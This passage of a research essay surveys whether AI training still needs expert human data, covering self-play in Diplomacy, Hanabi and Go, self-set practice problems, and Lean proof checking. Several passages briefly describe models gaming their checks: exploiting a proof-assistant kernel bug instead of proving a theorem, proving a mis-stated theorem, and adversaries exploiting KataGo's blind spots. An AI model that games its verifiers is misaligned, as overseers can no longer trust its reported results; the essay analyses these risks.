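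Ord also expects further scaling of reinforcement learning to run into limits, leaving models to improve mainly by thinking for longer, which costs money with each use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Falling costs make long reasoning more affordable, but they don't show whether the ability comes from human text or from the reward.

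### What this means for expert traces

Training on reasoning traces can still increase the number of problems a model can solve, which training on rewards alone often doesn't do. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, and it solved more problems than its base model however many attempts they allowed. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same dataset, one by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. On the Minerva benchmark, the copy trained by reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but the fine-tuned copy did better with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%).

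A small number of traces may be enough. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems at the edge of a model's ability or just beyond it. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Their method also changed which problems the model practiced on, so the traces may not account for all of the gain.

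Another model can write the traces, so a developer with access to a strong one may not need to commission solutions from experts. But that strong model was also trained first on human text, so much of the reasoning ability may still come from the expert reasoning in books, papers and web pages.

This matters most in fields where experts publish their conclusions but not how they reached them. A tax lawyer's opinion letter usually describes the recommended plan but includes little about the plans the lawyer rejected. A base model trained on such letters might have few useful habits for a reward to strengthen. Recordings of lawyers working through difficult cases could then be worth buying even for the parts of tax law that a program can check.

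## Games in which self-play needs human data

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games partly because Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Self-play has a mathematical guarantee in such games that it lacks in most others.

### The guarantee in chess and Go

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are at equilibrium when both choose at random, with each option equally likely.

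Let $v$ be the first player's average winnings when both sides follow an equilibrium. If the opponent switches to some other strategy, the opponent can't gain by it. Because any loss to the opponent goes to the first player, the first player still gets at least $v$:

$$u(\pi_1^*, \pi_2) \ge v \quad \text{for every strategy } \pi_2$$

Here $u$ is the first player's average winnings and $\pi_1^*$ is that player's equilibrium strategy. In a fair game $v$ is zero, so a player who follows the equilibrium will at least break even in the long run against any opponent. A program that has found the equilibrium doesn't need data on how people play.

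Self-play tends towards an equilibrium because each copy of the program exploits the other's weaknesses until training removes them. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory.

Knowledge of how people play can be useful even in a two-player zero-sum game, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees only that a player won't lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while playing paper wins every round. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that aims to win more from opponents who play badly by practicing against earlier versions of itself and against hand-written weak players that imitate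 common human styles.

### When conventions clash

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must keep to one side. The first number in each cell is your payoff, and the second is the other driver's:

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| You keep left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| You keep right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equally good equilibria, one where both drivers keep left and one where both keep right. A program that practices with a copy of itself will settle on one of them and score 1 every time. If it then drives in a country with the other convention, it will score 0. More self-play can't fix this, because the rules contain no information about which side people chose, but the program could learn this from a minute of watching local traffic.

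This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Even if two programs find different equilibria, each strategy still guarantees its own side at least the value of the game.

Language is a more complicated convention of the same kind. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a program learning from scratch in a cooperative game with free conversation would almost certainly not invent English. It would then be a terrible partner for an English speaker, no matter how long it trained.

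### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. Players reveal their orders at the same time. An attack often needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player, and the support order has to match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to propose alliances through their moves.

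Only one of Diplomacy's seven players can win outright, but self-play's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply, because two players can gain by cooperating against a third. Early neural-network programs for Diplomacy learned from human games. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used more than 150,000 of them.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained without any human games. DORA first played a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, and averaged 78% against top human players after an adjustment for luck, even though the players could practice against it beforehand.

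In the seven-player version, however, one DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, averaged 11% of the points. A player of equal strength would average one seventh, or 14.3%. One SearchBot among six DORAs averaged only 1.1%. DORA therefore played well, but mainly with partners that played the same way.

Even two DORAs didn't necessarily share the same conventions. The researchers trained a second DORA from a different random start, and each had an average score of only 3% to 8% in games against six copies of the other. They suggest that each training run had reached its own equilibrium, much as different countries have different driving rules.

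The 2022 program, Diplodocus, addressed this by keeping a model of human play throughout training. The researchers first trained a network to imitate people, which gave an "anchor policy", $\tau$. During self-play each player $i$ then tried to maximize

$$\tilde{u}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' strategies, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the player's strategy is from the human one. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. After many rounds of planning, the probability of a move $a$ is roughly proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the move's average score.

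Suppose people choose a cautious move 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the program estimates their values at 0.20 and 0.25. The formula still gives the cautious move a probability of about 85% when $\lambda = 0.1$, but only about 6% when $\lambda = 0.01$.

When planning, Diplodocus models players as using a range of $\lambda$ values, from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, it uses the smallest value for its own moves. It therefore models other players as behaving somewhat like people and searches for the strongest reply.

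The researchers tested several programs against a mix of other programs, most of them based on human play. They also entered four of the programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program.

| Program | How training used human games | Average score among programs | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Starting point and permanent anchor | 28% | 27% |
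| Diplodocus-Low | Starting point and permanent anchor | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Practiced against a fixed imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Not entered |
| DORA | Not at all | 13% | 13% |

Diplodocus-High ranked first and Diplodocus-Low third among the 43 players with at least five games, but the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. DORA, which was trained without human data, ranked 32nd, but its score was close to average. Experts who reviewed its games without knowing which program had played them complained that it attacked too many neighbors at once and didn't account for vindictiveness.

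DNVI is the most informative comparison with Go. Like AlphaGo Master, it started from human games, but ordinary self-play then made it play less like a human, and it scored about half as much as Diplodocus. The Diplomacy program had to keep using human games during self-play, while AlphaGo Master needed them only at the start.

### Coordination without human data

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colors and ranks, and try to build five stacks for a maximum of 25 points. Programs that train together often invent private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left", which is useless with a partner who doesn't know the code.

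Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to prevent such codes without using any human games. Their method looks for a strategy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

where $J$ is the team's score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' strategies, and $\phi$ randomly swaps labels that make no difference to the game. In Hanabi these labels are the colors. The "blue" code no longer works in training if the partner may see blue as red.

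"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates the idea with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play will settle on one of the nine, so two programs trained separately will match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-play, the paper's training method, chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one strangers can tell apart from the rest.

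In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues paired programs with partners from separate training runs:

| Training method | Score with its own training partner | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus the same prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score nearly the same when programs play only with their training partners, so a high self-play score is a poor measure of cooperation. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points when playing with the other-play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program.

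Other-play shows that a program can become a better partner without human data. But teams with the other-play program still lost all their lives in 45% of games. The method also needs someone to specify which labels are interchangeable. It avoids arbitrary conventions where it can, but it can't discover the ones people already use. It can't solve the driving problem because neither side of the road is distinctive in the way the 0.9 lever is, so two separately trained programs would still collide half the time.

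Later work on Hanabi has gone back to human games. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) describe coordination with people as unsolved, and they needed human games to build a test of it. They collected more than 147,000 games from a website where players share a set of conventions. They trained artificial partners to imitate these players, then improved these partners through self-play with a penalty for moving away from human play, as in Diplodocus. Other researchers can test their programs with the partners, but they get only 3,079 of the human games, to encourage methods that need little data.

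### Weaknesses in Go programs

Self-play can also leave a Go program with serious weaknesses, even though the guarantee should apply to Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo to exploit that program's mistakes.

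The first adversary exploited the scoring. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, which AlphaGo Zero also used in training, a doomed stone still counts until someone captures it. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the adversary passed too, ending the game and winning it. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a simple rule about when KataGo should pass stopped the attack.

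The researchers then trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search runs per move, well above what it needs to beat the best human players. With 10 million runs, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72%.

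The adversary otherwise plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

The mathematical guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium, which KataGo hadn't reached. A copy of KataGo is unlikely to set this trap because it has the same blind spot, so self-play rarely produces the games that would reveal the mistake. Programs like AlphaGo Zero add random noise to their search, but that evidently isn't enough for them to find a plan that takes dozens of moves.

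In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from hand-made positions with such rings. The original attack almost stopped working, but after more training the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 runs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defense and two others, training new adversaries against each:

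| Defense | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 search runs per move |
|---|---|
| Training from hand-made positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender | 42% |
| Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer | 78% |

All three of these attacks used some kind of ring. Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause. But they found that defending against any one attack took fairly little compute, so training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work.

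Newer work has found similar problems in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with the fighting game Street Fighter in which a specially trained opponent eventually beat the programs produced by every self-play method tested. In two-player Diplomacy, DORA succeeded against top players, but an opponent trained against it won 90.5% of their games.

These failures are weaker evidence that self-play needs human data than the failures in seven-player Diplomacy and Hanabi. More computation and more varied opponents could in principle fix a Go program, but they can't reveal which convention people use. Records of master games probably wouldn't have helped KataGo much either, because masters have little reason to set a trap that an amateur can escape. Online players did help by finding new versions of the ring, which the developer added to KataGo's training.

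### Expert data or human data

A program that has to cooperate with people needs information about them, but not necessarily from experts. Diplodocus's model of human play came from about 46,000 games on a public website. The model learned only from moves by the top half of rated players, which is a low standard for expertise. Much of the program's strength then came from reinforcement learning, and it used the human games to learn what to expect from other players.

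The same division could apply to teaching. A program that teaches fractions needs data from children on which mistakes they make and which explanations confuse them. An experienced teacher's lesson records would be useful partly because they contain the pupils' responses. In a negotiation, the program needs to know what the other side is likely to accept. If the other side is a tax inspector, the data has to come from experts, but the program would use it to predict them rather than copy them.

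Language models may already have much of this knowledge, since their training text includes many arguments, lessons and bargains between ordinary people. A system could also learn by dealing with people directly, as Silver and Sutton propose. Those interactions would still be human data, although nobody would have to commission them from experts. But a system that started with no knowledge of children would make its worst mistakes with its first pupils.

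## Whether models can set their own problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without worked solutions, but it practiced on questions that people had collected, each with an answer or a set of tests. If models could write their own practice problems, developers wouldn't need to collect problems either. A tax model might invent thousands of client files and work out the tax due on each. It would need a way to get the right answers, and the problems would have to be hard enough to teach it something but not so hard that every attempt failed.

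### Problems that a computer can answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model set itself problems about short computer programs, because anyone can find out what a program does by running it. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out whichever part is missing:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
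- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program produce a given output.
- **Induction:** write the program, given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description. Other pairs, which the model hasn't seen, test the result.

The same language model sets the problems and solves them. To set a deduction or abduction problem, it reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program with an input. A Python executor then runs the program to compute the output. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. The model tries to solve the accepted problems, the executor checks its answers, and reinforcement learning improves the model in both roles.

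If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for setting the problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula favors the hardest problems the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a problem the model solves once earns 0.875, while one it solves four times earns 0.5.

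Absolute Zero's best model with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points more than the best similar model trained on human-curated questions. But the models in this comparison didn't all have the same starting point:

| Training | Starting model | Curated examples | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
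| AceCoder (rule-based reward) | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |

Starting from the general Qwen model, Absolute Zero did slightly worse than Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on curated mathematics questions. The result is still impressive because Absolute Zero practiced only on its own programming puzzles. Some caution is needed, though, because Shao and colleagues found that a Qwen mathematics model improved even with random rewards. On a Llama model, Absolute Zero added 3.2 points and SimpleRL added 4.5.

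Learning to set good problems mattered less than learning to solve them. When the researchers trained the general Qwen model to do both, its average rose from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained it only as a solver, its average rose to 45.4, about 80% of the full improvement.

### When the model votes on its own answers

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the executor with a majority vote. It starts with two copies of a base model: a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. Training then treats the Solver's most common answer as correct.

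If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with the label, the Challenger's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains with GRPO on those where three to seven of its ten answers agreed.

Three rounds of training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1. The researchers measured an average of 46.4 for the same model trained with Absolute Zero. Voting can therefore improve a model, presumably because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

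Nothing outside the model corrects the vote. Suppose the Solver gets a question right four times and makes the same mistake six times. The mistake becomes the label, and the question passes the filter. GRPO then reinforces the mistake, as it would with a faulty answer key, and makes it even more likely to win the next vote. The Challenger adds to the problem because its reward is highest for questions that divide the Solver, which are often those where a vote is least reliable.

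VentureBeat reported that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels, judged against a strong language model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) found a similar decline in a related system, whose labels were 83% accurate after one round and 65% after five when compared with answers that people had checked. Harder questions probably explain part of this decline, but a solver trained with a memory of the causes of its errors reached 72% on the same fifth-round questions. In *AERO* (2026), majority-vote labels were only 35% accurate by the fifth round, although the reference answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and could be wrong.

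R-Zero's benchmark scores also stopped rising. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth round, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model's score peaked after the first. Huang and colleagues found that the decline began later in larger models but still occurred.

### Checks that don't rely on a vote

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used formal verification, which proves that a program meets a written specification for every permitted input. Ordinary software tests try only a few inputs, so a faulty program can pass them. A model proposes specifications, and a solver writes programs and their proofs. The solver trains only on programs that the verifier accepts.

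The verifier sometimes rejects correct programs, usually when it can't complete a proof. The researchers chose not to use GRPO because it would have penalized the model for writing those programs. The proposer's weights stay fixed, but its prompt includes earlier problems labeled by how often the solver succeeded.

They tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 78 programming problems that weren't in its training set:

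| Method | Solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Earlier system (AlphaVerus), without further training | 6.5% |
| Training on the 274 starting problems | 11.0% |
| Training that also used self-set problems | 25.3% |
| The same, without verifying solutions | 11.3% |

The extra problems were almost useless without verification. Practicing in several rounds, with verification, also helped. In a separate test, 1,000 new problems raised the success rate to 21.0% when the model wrote them all at once, and to 42.3% when it wrote them over five rounds and trained after each.

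Formal verification makes the label trustworthy, but it doesn't establish whether a problem is worth solving. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that returns an empty list may pass. The starting problems in this study came from people, which gave the proposer examples of sensible specifications. AlphaProof also trains on problem variants that a model generates, and a proof assistant checks the proofs.

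A model can also get a reliable answer by deciding on it before writing the rest of the problem. Wan and Chen (2026), in *LONGZERO*, used this for questions about long documents. The model invents a small fictional world and writes down some facts, a question and its answer. It then spreads the facts across eight long documents, along with misleading details. It tries each question several times and keeps only those it sometimes but not always answers correctly, 13% to 18% of the total. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 57.4 on tests of reading long texts, up from 54.7. Training on two datasets built from outside text gave 56.6 and 56.0.

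A tax model could work backwards in the same way, starting with a few transactions and their tax treatment and then hiding the transactions in bank statements and emails. This would teach it to find the relevant facts, but if it had the tax rule wrong, the answer would be wrong too.

### Practice environments

Many tasks require a series of actions instead of a single answer. An agent (a model that acts through software) might have to open an account, find a payment and correct it. To practice such tasks, it needs an environment that responds to its actions and can check whether it succeeded.

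The simplest approach is to let the model choose only the difficulty of its practice problems. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (Yu, Chen and Tan, 2026) describes LURE, a system that uses existing programs to generate logic puzzles, instructions to follow and questions about a fictional world. A proposer picks the difficulty and gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time. The solver also gets credit for partial progress. LURE raised a Qwen model's score on the fictional-world questions from 25.0% to 65.8%, compared with 50.8% for R-Zero, and its puzzle score from 11.6% to 16.9%. The model's score for following instructions fell slightly, from 63.0% to 61.2%. A Llama model's score on the fictional-world questions rose only from 0% to 4.2%, so even well-chosen practice may not help a weak starting model much.

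In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a whole environment as a Python program, including the rules, possible actions and scoring, and adds a hint. Its reward as designer is the solver's score with the hint minus the score without it. If the solver averages 0.2 without the hint and 0.8 with it, the reward is 0.6. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if the solver already completes it every time without the hint.

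With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher on eight benchmarks than the strongest method that used a fixed set of environments. It worked best when the designer could read documents from a large collection of training text and keep a record of earlier environments. The documents matter because a model that writes both the rules and the scoring can build its own misconceptions into an environment. For example, a simulated tax office could run without errors but reward an illegal deduction.

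*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this risk by using environments that people have already built. A proposer explores the environment, completes a task and then describes what it did. The system saves the final state of the environment, such as the contents of a database, and the solver succeeds if it reaches the same state. The task must be possible because the proposer has already done it. The system also saves intermediate states so that the solver can earn partial credit.

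On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and computer apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.7% of the tasks, compared with 62.7% after training on human-written tasks. Self-set tasks were therefore nearly as useful as human-written ones here. Agents did better still when they trained on their own tasks first and then on the human-written ones. But AppWorld's developers had already decided how its apps behave, which is much of what an agent needs to learn.

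### Open-ended problems without a verifier

Some tasks, such as giving advice on a family business, have no computable output or final state to check an answer against. For such tasks, *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses hints instead of a verifier. One model, the proposer, writes a question and a hint, and a second model, the generator, answers the question with and without the hint. The generator is then trained to prefer the answer it gave with the hint.

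The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the generator's view of its original answer. For a question $q$, a hint $h$ and an original answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the measure is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\pi$ gives the generator's probabilities and $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $a_t$. If the hint halves the probability of every token, $\delta$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A large value means that the hint made the original answer look much less likely.

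G-Zero added 3.7 points on AlpacaEval, where a language model grades answers to open-ended requests, and 5.2 points on the 2025 AIME. The second gain is more convincing because the AIME has definite answers. Still, $\delta$ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not whether the answer improves. If the proposer wrongly hinted that a trust would avoid all tax, the generator might give completely different and worse advice. The system discards the half of the pairs with the largest $\delta$, which may remove some of these cases. The paper's mathematical guarantee depends on the hinted answer usually being better.

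In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) instead train a judge alongside the other models. They argue that a fixed judge eventually holds the solver back because it can't recognize improvements beyond its own understanding. They update the judge on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was produced. In some pairs, they rank the solver's answer above the challenger's, since only the solver has practiced answering. In others, they rank an answer built by splitting the question into smaller parts above the solver's direct answer.

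J-Zero beat the alternatives by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with verifiable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them. However, its judge started as a ready-made reward model, so the system used other developers' preference data even though it is described as learning from "zero data". The pairs can also be wrong. For example, splitting up a question about a family business could produce separate answers on tax, control and inheritance that don't work together.

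Another option is to give the judge information that the solver lacks. In *SCOPE* (2026), one copy of a model reads a document and writes a task, and a judge uses a rubric based on the same document. The solver sees only the task and has to search for what it needs. The extra knowledge comes from whoever wrote the document.

### What people still supply

The word "zero" in these systems' names refers mainly to practice problems. Every system began with a model trained on human text, and some, including LURE, began with one that developers had also trained to follow instructions. People supplied other things too:

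| System | What decides whether an answer is good | What else people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A Python executor | Three types of problem and one optional example program |
| R-Zero | The solver's majority vote | The choice of mathematics as the subject |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | A formal verifier | Starting problems and the specification language |
| LURE | Programs that check each type of task | The task generators and their difficulty settings |
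| SPADE | Code that the model writes | Documents and a standard format for environments |
| Explorer-Zero | A match with a saved state | The environments |
| G-Zero | A preference for answers given with hints | Instructions for writing questions and hints |
| J-Zero | A judge that keeps training | The judge's original training |

Most of this isn't expert data in the usual sense. A Python executor can check answers for any number of programs, so nobody has to grade them. But people still chose kinds of problems that suited the available checks. A tax calculator could check calculations in the same way, but there is no equivalent for deciding how much risk a family should take.

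### Why improvement levels off

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play stalls when a model produces more data without producing more that it can learn. They define learnable information by looking for the model $P$ that gives the shortest total description of some data $X$:

$$\text{total length} = |P| - \mathbb{E}\left[\log P(X)\right]$$

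Here $|P|$ is the length of the model's description, and the other term measures how much of the data the model fails to predict. The definition considers only models within set limits on size and computing. The learnable information is the value of $|P|$ for the model with the smallest sum of the two terms. A page of the letter A contains very little learnable information, because a tiny model predicts all of it. A page of coin tosses also contains very little, because no model can predict them. A page of algebra contains more, because its rules take some space to write down but make the page easier to predict.

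A model can learn from problems it wrote itself partly because some problems are easier to create than to solve. For example, it may be able to multiply two large prime numbers but not recover them from the product. If it chooses the primes first, it can set a problem whose answer it knows but couldn't have worked out. Trying to solve many such problems might teach it something about factoring, unless they are so hard that the answers look random to it.

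Liu and colleagues conclude that lasting improvement requires three things. First, the model must keep finding problems that are easier to set and check than to solve, and it must get better at setting and checking them as it gets better at solving them. Second, its size or thinking time must grow. Third, it must look for outside information that suits its current ability, because a closed system eventually runs out of new material.

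In their small experiment with Absolute Zero's three types of problem, learnable information fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of growing. The solver got worse, and the problems became more alike. This fits their explanation, but they didn't build a system that met all three requirements and show that it kept improving. They acknowledge that their measure of learnable information is new and that closing the gap between checking and solving currently works only in fields where answers are easy to check.

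AlphaGo Zero suggests that some self-play systems may not need all three. It went from random moves to superhuman play with a network of fixed size and no information beyond the rules. Go may be unusual, since two opponents can create an enormous variety of positions from very short rules. A model that writes its own tax problems, by contrast, could keep inventing new clients without ever learning that the law had changed.

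None of these language-model systems has been shown to improve indefinitely. *π-Play* (2026), which trains a model using a teacher copy that sees extra information, gained little after its second round. The full system in *Learning What to Practice* peaked at 72.3% in the fifth round and fell to 71.4% by the seventh. J-Zero improved the longest, through at least ten rounds, while the systems it was compared with got worse after two. This is strong evidence that a better judge can delay a plateau, but ten rounds can't rule out a later one.

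These studies are also far smaller than the training runs of leading commercial models. The main experiment in *Propose, Solve, Verify* took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors. LURE's settings allow at most 9,216 attempts at problems over eight rounds, while R1-Zero made about 5.3 million. The largest models in SPADE and Explorer-Zero had 30 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1-Zero's base model.

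Larger models might do better. Absolute Zero added 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points to coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and R-Zero's larger models declined later. But more computing power wouldn't correct a label that the model consistently gets wrong. *SPADE* cites reports that major laboratories were considering spending over $1 billion a year on training environments. Some of that money could go to environments that models write, but the sum suggests that laboratories expect to pay for good practice problems.

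## Mathematics checked by proof assistants

Proof assistants are the closest thing to a perfect verifier outside games. Mathematicians who check an ordinary proof sometimes miss mistakes. In formal mathematics, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a language with exact rules, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. R1-Zero could earn a reward for reaching the right number through bad reasoning, but a model trained against a proof assistant earns one only if every step of its proof passes the check.

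Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, argue that a verifier must be correct, take few resources to run and be hard to exploit, even by a model trained against it. They count proof checkers, game rules and program execution among the few that qualify. In a small experiment, they generated many short programs and used one of two checkers to select the best. One checker ran each program on eight test cases, while the other was trained to score programs on surface features. Without selection, a single program passed about 8% of the cases. When selecting from 2,048 programs, the first checker's choice passed 83%, but the second's passed only 10%, because a larger pool contained more incorrect programs that it scored highly. The second checker was deliberately crude, and in a larger version of the experiment the quality of its choices levelled off instead of getting worse.

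### What Lean checks

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. This is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```lean
example : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line states that for any propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then so is "Q and P". The second line proves this by taking a proof of P, called `hp`, and a proof of Q, called `hq`, and returning them in the opposite order. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" in other programming languages, and a proof as an object of that type. A computer can therefore check the proof mechanically by checking that the object has the right type.

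People usually build longer proofs with tactics, small programs that construct the proof object. For this theorem, `intro P Q h; simp [h]` is enough. A bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because another program, the kernel, checks the finished object.

The kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a brief spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner hasn't seen one do this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

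### Proving the wrong theorem

No checker can tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, includes a faulty version that says "natural numbers" instead. In Lean these include zero, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ is a counterexample. Lean would never accept a proof of the faulty version, but it would accept this one-line proof that a counterexample exists:

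```lean
example : ∃ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 ∧ a^n + b^n = c^n :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, 3, by norm_num⟩
```

The proof is valid, but it has nothing to do with Fermat's theorem. A model rewarded for settling famous problems might learn to look for mistakes like this.

Contradictory assumptions also make a statement trivial to prove. "If $x$ is a real number and $x^2 = -1$, then every whole number is prime" is a valid theorem, because no such $x$ exists. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepMind's researchers found such statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems, and corrected them.

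An expert can usually spot such errors by reading the statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable evidence because leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false. But a definition that included too many groups could produce a weaker theorem that was still provable.

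Sometimes the code proves a different result from the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Lean still made a difference, because the three papers later retracted over a sign error had no Lean code.

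### How AlphaProof learned

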